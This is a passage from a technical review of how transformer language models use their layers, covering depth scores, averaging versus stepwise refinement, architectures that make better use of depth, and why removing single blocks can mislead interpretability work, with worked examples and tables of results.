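If a model solved problems in stages, each in a deeper block than the last, it should use late blocks more for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average block number weighted by each block's effect on later tokens. The score did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems or with the number of facts the model had to chain together to answer a question. With only 20 examples at each level, a small increase could have gone unnoticed.

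### Do deeper models do anything new?

A deeper model might use its extra blocks for computations that a shallower one cannot do, or it might spread the same computations over more steps. To find out, Csordás and colleagues fitted a linear map from the residual stream of Qwen2.5 1.5B (28 blocks) to that of Qwen2.5 14B (48 blocks) for every pair of depths. The maps fit best between points at the same relative depth. For example, the stream a quarter of the way up the small model best predicted the stream a quarter of the way up the large one. They conclude that the larger model is more likely a stretched version of the smaller one.

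The result counts against the idea that the large model repeats the small one's computations in its first 28 blocks and uses the other 20 for something new. But the large model could still compute something new, because the fits measure error over the whole stream. They can miss a new feature that occupies only a small part of it, even if that feature matters for predictions.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated several of these measurements on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They define effective depth as the point where a model switches from building features to refining its prediction. They locate it in different ways, including where the cosine similarity changes from negative to positive and where the overlap between the logit lens's five most likely tokens and the model's final five first exceeds 30%.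 The table gives both points, measured on GSM8K, as fractions of total depth. The reasoning versions are the same models after DeepSeek trained them to write out long solutions.

| Size | Blocks | Sign change, base | Sign change, reasoning | Overlap, base | Overlap, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
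| 32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the fraction stays roughly constant as models get larger and that reasoning models do not use more of their depth for each token. They attribute these models' better reasoning to their longer written solutions. Effective depth also changed little between everyday sentence completion and competition mathematics.

The comparison between base and reasoning models is fairly convincing, because neither measure shows a consistent shift. The evidence on size is weaker. The four model sizes have only three different depths, and the base models' sign change moves from 0.43 to 0.73. The two measures also place the start of refinement at different depths. A third measure gave implausible results, placing the transition in the 1.5B reasoning model at 7% of depth on GSM8K but at 75% and 89% on the other two tasks. Hu and colleagues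 acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

### Waste, refinement or averaging?

Small late updates fit at least three accounts. Training may have failed to make use of the late blocks, as the Curse of Depth implies. The blocks may refine the prediction step by step, each continuing from where the last one stopped. Or many blocks may make similar but imperfect attempts at the same job, so that their errors partly cancel when the stream adds them up. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, argue for averaging. The accounts make different predictions:

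| | Waste | Stepwise refinement | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of late blocks on the current prediction | Small | Large in total | Large in total |
| Dependence of late blocks on one another | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Directions of neighbouring updates | No clear prediction | Similar | Nearly unrelated |
| Avoidable loss in a model of n blocks | Stops falling | About 1/n³ | About 1/n |

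The last row follows from how errors add up. Under averaging, each of n blocks supplies 1/n of the required change, with an independent error proportional to 1/n. These errors add like the steps of a random walk, so their total is proportional to √n × 1/n, or 1/√n. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the added loss is proportional to 1/n.

Under stepwise refinement, the blocks approximate a smooth curve with short straight steps. With n blocks, each step has length 1/n and misses the curve by about 1/n². The total error is then about √n × 1/n², which is 1/n³ when squared. Doubling the depth would therefore cut the avoidable loss to an eighth under refinement, compared with half under averaging.

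Liu and colleagues tested this on about 200 training results from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study how loss depends on model size and data. They fitted the loss with separate terms for width, depth and the amount of training data. The depth term was inversely proportional to depth to the power 1.2 ± 0.3, which is close to the prediction for averaging and far from that for refinement. The result also counts against the idea that extra depth is simply wasted, because adding depth kept reducing the loss.

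They also found that the first and last blocks of the Pythia models turned the stream by nearly 90 degrees, while the middle blocks of the 410-million-parameter model turned it by about 26 degrees each. This pattern held for 99.6% of tokens. The rest, mostly the first tokens of documents, hardly turned in the middle blocks. Massive activations probably explain these exceptions, since an ordinary update can barely turn a vector that consists almost entirely of one or two huge values.

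In deeper Pythia models, the average turn in the middle blocks was smaller, roughly in proportion to 1/n for a model with n blocks. If the growth of the stream were the only cause, the decline would be slower. Averaging 1/√k over n blocks gives about 2/√n, so doubling the depth would reduce the average turn by about 30%, while the 1/n trend halves it. The Pythia models also differ in width, but the faster decline suggests that training divides the computation into smaller steps when more blocks are available.

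Neighbouring updates were only weakly correlated, as averaging predicts. This alone is weak evidence, because two random directions in hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Liu and colleagues therefore trained small residual networks to imitate a 128-block teacher network. When all the teacher's blocks had the same weights, the path was smooth, and after enough training the loss fell as 1/n³. When the blocks had independent weights, the path was jagged, the loss fell as 1/n, and the updates resembled those of real language models.

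However, a refining model that hasn't finished training could produce the same exponent as an averaging one. The students of the smooth teacher also showed a loss of about 1/n early in training, and this phase lasted much longer when the teacher put most of its probability on a few outputs. Language models often make such sharply peaked predictions, and developers usually stop training them while the loss is still falling.

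The skipping experiments on Llama 3.1 70B help distinguish averaging from strict refinement. If each late block continued the previous block's computation, skipping one should change what the following blocks add. Csordás and colleagues found little such change, which fits averaging better. This is still compatible with their view that late blocks refine the output distribution, because many nearly independent corrections can also refine a prediction.

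Averaging also can't fully explain the small changes. Single middle or late blocks are critical for mathematics in some models, and running the middle blocks in a different order hurts reasoning more than other abilities. Liu and colleagues accept a milder form of specialisation, in which blocks form groups with different functions and averaging happens within each group. Their example is Pythia 12B completing "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". After corrupting the landmark's name, they restored the original vector at one position and depth at a time. Restoring it could recover the answer in two separate groups of blocks, an early one at the name and a later one at "downtown".

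### Can a different kind of training change the pattern?

Kapl and colleagues show that it can, while keeping the standard pre-normalised design in the final model. They started with four-block models. At each stage of training, they copied four blocks from the middle of the stack, inserted the copies there and continued training. The finished 1.7-billion-parameter models had almost exactly the same loss as one trained at full depth from the start.

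But the grown models used their late blocks more. On a variable-tracking task, the ordinary model's predictions were nearly as accurate by layer 18 as at the final layer, while the grown models' predictions kept improving to the end. Accuracy on mathematical word problems rose from 13.8% to 16.1% or 18.6%, depending on which blocks the researchers copied. Pre-normalisation therefore doesn't make underused late blocks inevitable. The equal losses also show that using late blocks more doesn't necessarily improve next-token prediction overall.

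Muhtar and colleagues tried to make more blocks effective by reducing the stream's growth. They varied several features they group under "sparsity", including weight decay, the length of training texts, and the use of mixtures of experts, which use only some of the MLP weights for each token. They counted effective blocks as before, by replacing each block with a matrix.

In a 1.2-billion-parameter model with 16 blocks, moderate weight decay raised the number of effective blocks from 12 to 13 and lowered perplexity from 15.63 to 14.83. Ten times as much weight decay reduced the variance further, but left only 11 effective blocks and a perplexity of 15.55. Training on texts of 8,192 tokens rather than 2,048 also reduced performance on both measures. Lower variance therefore does not guarantee better use of depth. A mixture-of-experts model had 15 effective blocks out of 16, compared with 13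 in an ordinary model that used as many weights per token. Most of these differences are only one or two blocks.

The effect was larger in deeper models. An ordinary 32-block version with 1.2 billion parameters had about 17 effective blocks. A combination of longer texts, weight decay, a mixture of experts and attention heads that share part of their computation raised this to 24, or 75% of the blocks, the same proportion as in the ordinary 16-block model. Average accuracy on two tests also rose to 44.1%, more than four points above the 16-block model. Because the combination changed several things at once, these results don't show how much lower variance contributed to the gain in accuracy.

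*LayerRoPE* takes the opposite approach and lets the stream grow even more. Srivastava and Kanan replaced the separate normalisation gains with one shared set, which the model scales and rotates according to depth and applies at both the input and the output of each sublayer. The trained models scaled down the inputs to deep sublayers and scaled up their outputs. At 1.3 billion parameters, the stream's variance was 4 to 100 times that of the standard design, yet the model reached the standard model's loss with an estimated 3.4 times less computation. In the narrow models of up to 512 blocks, loss fell almost without interruption as depth increased. A model with a large residual stream can evidently still make good use of depth.

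More radical designs change the residual connection itself. *DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten architectures at about 400 million parameters, using narrower models at greater depths and the best learning rate for each architecture. In Hyper-Connections, the model keeps four parallel streams and learns how to mix them. In full attention residuals, each sublayer takes as input a weighted mixture of the embedding and all earlier sublayer outputs, with weights that depend on the token.

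| Design | Loss, 16 blocks | Loss, 32 blocks | Late pairs with strong influence | Late pairs sensitive to swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-normalisation | 2.759 | 2.782 | 1% | 8% |
| Hyper-Connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | 7% | 35% |
| Full attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 | 16% | 46% |

(The last two columns are for the 32-block models and cover pairs of blocks in the last three quarters of the stack.) At a fixed size, extra depth made the standard model slightly worse, while the other two kept improving up to 70 blocks. LayerNorm Scaling and the other normalisation variants gained little or nothing from depth. Full attention residuals still helped at 1.6 billion parameters, but it was unclear whether Hyper-Connections did, perhaps because they need more careful tuning at larger sizes.

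Going from 16 to 70 blocks without adding parameters raised the computation needed to process a 4,096-token text by nearly half and more than doubled the memory for stored attention data. The developers of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 have adopted designs related to the two successful ones, attention residuals and Hyper-Connections. *DepthBench* also tests a variant of attention residuals that saves earlier outputs only at intervals, and a variant of Hyper-Connections that restricts the mixing to keep the training of large models stable. Both variants did well overall, but they worked best at 20 and 24 blocks, respectively, and got worse with more. In the 32-block model that saves outputs at intervals, the first eight blocks mostly reread the embedding.

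Removing single blocks doesn't always reveal better use of depth. It did harm across a broad range of depths in the model with full attention residuals. In the model with Hyper-Connections, later blocks influenced one another more than in the standard model, and their order mattered much more. Yet the removal results were much like the standard model's, with by far the most damage from removing the first block and little from removing most later ones.

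## What can the removal of one block not tell about its function?

Removing a block shows how well the rest of the model works without it, not what the block does. Performance may not drop even if the block supplies vital information, because another block may supply the same information or make up for the loss. Performance can also drop sharply for reasons that have little to do with what the block computes. A block that is important by this measure may be unimportant by another. In every transformer with up to 14 billion parameters that Abbes and colleagues tested, the blocks whose removal hurt performance most tended to be the ones that fine-tuning changed least.

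### When either of two blocks is enough

Suppose blocks A and B write the same feature into the residual stream, and later blocks need only one copy. Removing either block alone leaves the loss unchanged, but removing both raises it by 10. Single removals would give each block a score of 0, even though the model depends on the feature they write.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, share out the credit differently. Start with neither block, add the two back one at a time, and record how much each addition lowers the loss. If A comes first, it lowers the loss by 10 and B then adds nothing. If B comes first, the figures swap. The average over the two orders gives each block 5. With n blocks, the Shapley value of block A is

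φ(A) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with A) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of blocks other than A, |S| is the number of blocks in S, and v(S) is the model's performance with only those blocks in place. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the blocks in S come before A.

A Shapley value of 5 does not reveal redundancy by itself, however. Three quite different relations between A and B produce it:

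| Relation | Cost of removing A | Cost of removing B | Cost of removing both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either block is enough | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Each contributes separately | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| The model needs both | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

To tell these cases apart, an experimenter needs the single costs and the joint cost.

Exact Shapley values are also infeasible to compute for a real model. Llama 3 8B has 64 sublayers, which form 2⁶⁴ possible sets. When Zhang and colleagues used Shapley values to find their cornerstone layers, they removed at most four neighbouring sublayers at a time, which leaves about 250 combinations. They reasoned that nearby layers interact most and that a model missing many layers performs at chance anyway. The three highest-scoring sublayers accounted for 29% of the total score in Llama 3 8B and about 37% in Llama 3 70B and Mixtral. But two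 distant sublayers that could replace each other would still both score 0, because this method never removes them together.

Researchers have found redundancy of this kind in GPT-2. In a standard test, the model must complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". An attention sublayer consists of several heads, each with its own weights over the tokens, and GPT-2 completes these sentences partly with a few heads that copy the right name. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), ablating the three main heads changes the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate.

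*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) reports a similar overlap between layers. Blocking attention to a name in one layer reduced the model's use of that name as a shortcut by up to 41 percentage points. Blocking it in four layers together had a larger effect than blocking it in any single layer.

Removing one block at a time can understate how much a group of layers matters. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) studied image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba layers, which carry a running summary along the sequence instead of looking back at every position. Removing all the layers of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the single removals added together.

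*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) treats it as a sign of redundancy when removing blocks together does more damage than the sum of removing each alone. But large disturbances can also do disproportionate harm for other reasons. To check this, Kousar and Zia applied scrambled disturbances of the same size at the same places. These compounded far less than the real removal of a whole group, so the content of the layers mattered. For neighbouring pairs, however, scrambled disturbances reproduced most of the extra damage if they were aligned with each other as in the real removal. Extra damage from removing two adjacent blocks is therefore weak evidence of redundancy unless the experiment includes such a control.

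### Self-repair

Later parts of a model can also change their output in response to an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this with a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced one sublayer's output at a time with that sublayer's output on other prompts.

The researchers compared two quantities for each sublayer. The direct effect is how much the sublayer's output adds to the predicted token's score while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much that score changes when they ablate the sublayer and let all later ones respond. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because an ablation should also disrupt later computation, but it was smaller on most prompts and in most layers.

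In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. The late MLPs also compensated. In the intact model, they often lowered the score of the most likely token, and after the ablation they lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23, the lost direct effect predicted 92% of the variance in the later response, which came almost entirely from the MLPs. The developers had trained this model without dropout (randomly switching off parts during training), so dropout cannot explain the effect.

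When a head is removed, the late MLPs stop offsetting part of its effect, which is not really a repair. Suppose that a head adds 1 to the correct token's score and that a later MLP, responding to the head's output, subtracts 0.7, leaving a net contribution of 0.3. Without the head, the MLP no longer subtracts 0.7, so the score drops by only 0.3. Because the head's direct effect is 1, the model appears to have repaired the other 0.7.

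Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, repeated the comparison for single attention heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for the Pythia and smaller GPT-2 models. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, though it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

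Some of this compensation needs no response from any later head or MLP. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream. The final normalisation then divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. If S and S′ are the lengths before and after the ablation,

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

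If the original score is 15, a head contributes 0.5, and ablating it shortens the stream by 2%, the score changes by about 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21, so normalisation alone offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they call this figure rough. They attribute much of the remaining self-repair to small sets of neurons that behave like the MLP in the example above. These neurons differed between texts, and Rushing and Nanda doubt that self-repair has a single explanation.

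Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. They moved these neurons' activations in steps from the normal value (a dose of 1) through a neutral midpoint (0) to the value for the opposite statement (−1) and beyond. At each step, they measured how much 81 later neurons and other directions contributed to the verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution depended on the dose:

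contribution = own + γ × dose

Here "own" and γ are constants for each direction. The measured lines were nearly straight, whereas a backup that switches on only after damage would give a flat line and then a jump. Fits to three doses predicted the values at the doses in between with an R-squared of 0.65 to 0.91. For 52 of the 68 directions, γ was negative, so these directions were already opposing the main neurons in the intact model, and the ablation only reduced that opposition.

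This account is compatible with dormant backups. If "own" is 1 and γ is −1, a direction contributes nothing at a dose of 1 and a full unit at a dose of 0, so it looks idle until the damage occurs. But the evidence is narrow, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose weights relate to words for truth and falsehood. They also tested GPT-2 on the task with the two names, where seven of the ten heads they could reach fitted the law. The law holds only for doses between −1 and 1, the range that occurs naturally. Below −1 the response levelled off, and deleting a block can push the stream well outside the natural range. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response on the true-or-false task, much less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%, so the mix of causes probably varies with the task and the component.

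Whole blocks can also partly cancel each other's updates. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the updates of neighbouring blocks over about 100,000 tokens. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models, the average cosine between a block's update and the next one's was about −0.2, mainly in the first two-thirds of the stack. If both updates have the same length, the second cancels a fifth of the first. GPT-2 and the Phi models did not show this pattern.

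When Patrawala and colleagues doubled one block's update, the next block opposed it more strongly. When they removed the update, the next block often added back part of the missing vector, especially early in the stack. Even in normal use, then, the next block cancels part of what a block writes. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one block writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this. If they are right, the damage from removing a block reflects only the features that the next block would have kept.

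### What goes in the block's place

Redundancy and self-repair make a block look less important than it is, but the ablation itself can make it look more important. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage. Deletion, the only kind that reflects the component's importance, is the loss of information about the input that later computation needs. Spoofing is the harm caused by whatever replaces the component's output, which can make the model treat the text as a different text or put the model in a state that never occurred in training.

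Their remedy is to replace the component's output with the constant vector that does the least damage, which they find by gradient descent, starting from the average output. No other replacement that ignores the input can do better. If an experimenter inserts outputs at random, the expected loss is an average over many constants, so it can't be lower than the loss from the best one. Since the best constant also contains no information about the input, any further damage from another such replacement must be spoofing.

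Li and Janson compared the replacement options for every attention head and MLP in the smallest GPT-2, using the task with the two names. Their reference was counterfactual replacement, which swaps in the component's output on the same sentence with different names and so disturbs little else.

| What replaces the output | Damage for the median component (best constant = 1) | Rank correlation with the counterfactual scores |
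|---|---|---|
| Zero (skipping) | 9.0 | 0.59 |
| Output on a random other input | 5.6 | 0.83 |
| Average output | 3.0 | 0.83 |
| Best constant | 1 | 0.91 |
| Output on the same sentence with other names | 1.1 | 1 |

For the median component, spoofing therefore accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the damage from skipping. Skipping also changes which components look important, as its lower rank correlation shows. These figures are for heads and MLPs on one narrow task, so whole blocks on ordinary text could behave differently.

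Replacing a block's output with the best constant can also underestimate the block's importance, because it tests only whether the model needs that output to vary with the text, whereas skipping the block tests whether the model needs the output at all. If a block wrote the same vector at every token of every text, the best constant would reproduce it and the block would score 0, even if skipping it ruined the model. Massive activations are close to this case, but they occur at only a few tokens, so the constant would have to depend on the position to reproduce them.

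In Mistral 7B's last block, replacing the MLP's output with its average raised perplexity by more than skipping the MLP did (4.51 against 3.05). Skipping the MLP is the same as replacing its output with zero, which is also a constant. The constant that gives the lowest perplexity on the same text would therefore raise it by no more than 3.05, and perhaps by much less.

Salfati's scores for GPT-2 combine both kinds of damage, because two-bit rounding adds noise as well as removing part of a block's function.

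Kousar and Zia's scrambled disturbances can separate the effect of losing what a block computed from the effect of the size of the change. Replacing a layer's output with its average shifts the residual stream by some vector. The control shuffles that vector's dimensions and applies the shift at the same place, so the disturbance has the same length but no longer relates to what the layer computed. If both do equal damage, the layer's score reflects how sensitive that position is to any disturbance.

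In the smallest MambaVision model, the real ablations lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled ones lowered it by the same amount to within about 0.04 points. The test did detect content in DeiT-Small and Swin-T, two image classifiers that use only attention. Some real ablations lowered accuracy more than their controls did, by up to 4.2 points in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 point in Swin-T.

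The same control would be easy to add to a sweep of a language model. However, shuffling would be too disruptive in models with massive activations, because it would move huge values into dimensions that normally hold small ones. Kousar and Zia's alternative control would suit these models better because it flips the sign of randomly chosen dimensions but keeps each value's magnitude in its original dimension.

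### Averages over tokens

A small rise in average loss can come from a large effect on a few tokens. Suppose removing a block raises the loss by 5 on one token in a thousand and changes nothing elsewhere. Average loss rises by 0.005 and perplexity by 0.5%, a tenth of the increase from removing an unremarkable middle block of GPT-2 Medium. But the probability of the right answer on those tokens falls to less than a hundredth of its former value. Removing block 23 of Qwen2.5-7B disrupts arithmetic, but the block could easily look ordinary in a sample of plain prose.

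Uneven effects like this seem to be common. Rushing and Nanda found that attention heads have large direct effects on only a small fraction of tokens, so they measured self-repair on the 2% where each head's effect was largest. The opposition between neighbouring blocks also varies by token. In Llama 3.1 8B, Patrawala and colleagues counted an average of 12.4 pairs of neighbouring blocks with clearly opposed updates at a line break, but 7.6 at the word "sustainability". Numbers, dates and punctuation had some of the highest counts, perhaps because their meaning depends more on the surrounding text.

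Changes in loss can also cancel when averaged. If removing a block raises the loss by 1 on half of the tokens and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average stays the same even though every prediction has changed. KL divergence cannot cancel this way because it is never negative, but averaging it still dilutes effects that occur on only a few tokens. Listing the tokens with the largest changes alongside the average would reveal such cases if the sample is large enough to include them, and sorting those tokens by type would give a first clue to the block's function.

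### Costly to remove, slow to change

A block's "importance" can mean how much the model depends on it, or how much the block changes when the model learns something new. Abbes and colleagues measured dependence as the rise in loss after skipping a block. To measure change, they fine-tuned each model on ten tasks with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the existing weights, and recorded the size of the update to each block's weights. They then ranked the blocks by each measure and correlated the two rankings.

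As a check, they retrained many of the models without LoRA, adjusting all the weights. The table gives both correlations.

| Model | Correlation, LoRA | Correlation, all weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −0.25 | −0.27 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.47 | −0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.23 | −0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.06 | −0.23 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.07 | not run |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.74 | −0.76 |
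| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.48 | −0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.62 | −0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.01 | not run |
| Mamba-130M | +0.22 | +0.11 |
| Mamba-370M | +0.22 | +0.35 |
| Mamba-790M | +0.25 | +0.41 |
| Mamba-2.8B | +0.28 | not run |

In the smaller transformers, removing early blocks does the most damage, while fine-tuning changes late blocks the most. Leaving out block 0 moves the average LoRA correlation between the two measures only from −0.39 to −0.35 for transformers up to 14B, so block 0 is not the only cause of this pattern. In the two largest transformers, removing early blocks still does the most damage, but fine-tuning changes some early blocks as well as late ones, and the correlation disappears.

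The positive correlations in the Mamba models are weak. Removing layers near either end does the most damage, while fine-tuning changes the middle layers most, so the two regions overlap only partly. Falcon-Mamba-7B, a larger model of the same kind, has a correlation of −0.02. The two designs differ clearly in small and medium models, but differ little in the largest ones.

A simplified calculation shows why the measures can disagree. Treat a block as a single weight w, and suppose that changing it by d alters the loss on a new task by

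gd + ½hd²

where g is the slope and h the curvature. Fine-tuning moves the weight to the lowest point, a distance of g/h. Removal sets the weight to zero, so d = −w and the cost is ½hw² − gw. With w = 1 and g = 0.1, a curvature of 10 gives a change of 0.01 and a removal cost of 4.9. A curvature of 1 gives a change of 0.1 and a cost of 0.4. The weight with the higher curvature costs 12 times as much to remove and changes a tenth as much. In the transformers where Abbes and colleagues estimated curvature, it was indeed higher in blocks that were costly to remove and lower in those that fine-tuning changed most.

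The blocks that change most also don't seem to be the best ones to train. In six Qwen3 and Llama models, Abbes and colleagues trained only the blocks with the largest changes, then only those with the smallest. Training the blocks that change most gave better results on only 23% of tasks for the Llama models and 29% for Qwen3. It also caused more forgetting in transformers. After the same blocks were trained on a second task, perplexity on the first task rose to 3.2 times its earlier level, compared with 2.3 times for the blocks that change least. Calling a block "important for fine-tuning" is therefore ambiguous too.

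### Testing a label such as "feature construction"

Removing single blocks is still a sensible first step. It gives causal evidence, because the experimenter changes the model and observes the result. It also takes few runs: 80 for an 80-block model, compared with 3,160 to test every pair. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so self-repair can hide a good part of an effect without changing which components stand out. For an engineer who wants to delete one block, the drop in performance after removing it is the right measure, whatever the block does.

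The effect of damaging a block isn't enough to justify a label such as "feature construction". Salfati gave that label to blocks 2 to 4 of GPT-2, where corrupting the MLPs changed predictions considerably. The same scores could arise if those MLPs wrote a few huge, nearly constant values, or if later blocks were sensitive to noise at that depth. Whipp found that almost all the variance in block 2's MLP output lies along one direction, which fits the first explanation well, although directions with little variance could still hold features. Lad and colleagues' "feature engineering" stage has better support, because classifiers were most accurate near the middle of the stack at telling a river bank from a bank that is robbed. But a classifier shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it or that those blocks created it.

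A claim about a block's function should specify a feature and how removing the block will affect it. Suppose that blocks 2 to 4 determine which meaning of "bank" a sentence uses. Removing all three should then hurt predictions that depend on that meaning more than it hurts other predictions. It should also hurt them more than scrambled disturbances of the same size do. If it doesn't, other blocks may be compensating. *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes a way to find them. The experimenter ablates each of the other components twice, once with the suspected blocks intact and once with them removed, and looks for components whose ablation does much more damage in the second case.

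Patching is a more specific test. The experimenter runs the model on two matched sentences, one about a river bank and one about a robbed bank, and copies the residual stream at the word "bank" from the robbery run into the river run. If copying it after block 4 makes the model continue with money instead of water, the stream at that point carries the distinction. If copying it before block 2 has no effect, the distinction probably arose in blocks 2 to 4. The inserted vectors come from real text, so they are closer than zeros to what the model normally processes, although they can still conflict with the rest of the sentence. A failed patch is harder to interpret, because later blocks may recompute the meaning from the other words.

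Removal also differs from patching, which can show that certain activations are enough to change the model's answer. Removal shows whether the model still works without them. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compared the two methods on the same parts of a pretrained model, and their results disagreed considerably in all five cases.

The most direct approach is to erase the feature itself. Researchers often train a linear classifier, called a probe, to read a feature from the stream, and then delete the one direction that the probe uses. Jiang (2026) found in *Refit the Probe* that this doesn't remove the information. On a bracket-counting task, a new probe trained after the deletion was as accurate as the original, at 100%. A two-dimensional example shows why. If the stream stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy, deleting that copy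 leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second copy.

Jiang instead deleted one direction after another until, where possible, no linear probe could beat chance. In two small pretrained models fine-tuned for such tasks, this removed 71% and 89% of the accuracy, while deleting the same number of random directions removed less than 3%. In every pretrained model, the feature was easiest to read several blocks above where deleting it did the most harm. The depth at which a classifier works best is therefore a poor guide to where the model depends on a feature. The method removes only what a linear probe can read, so it could leave a nonlinearly stored feature intact.
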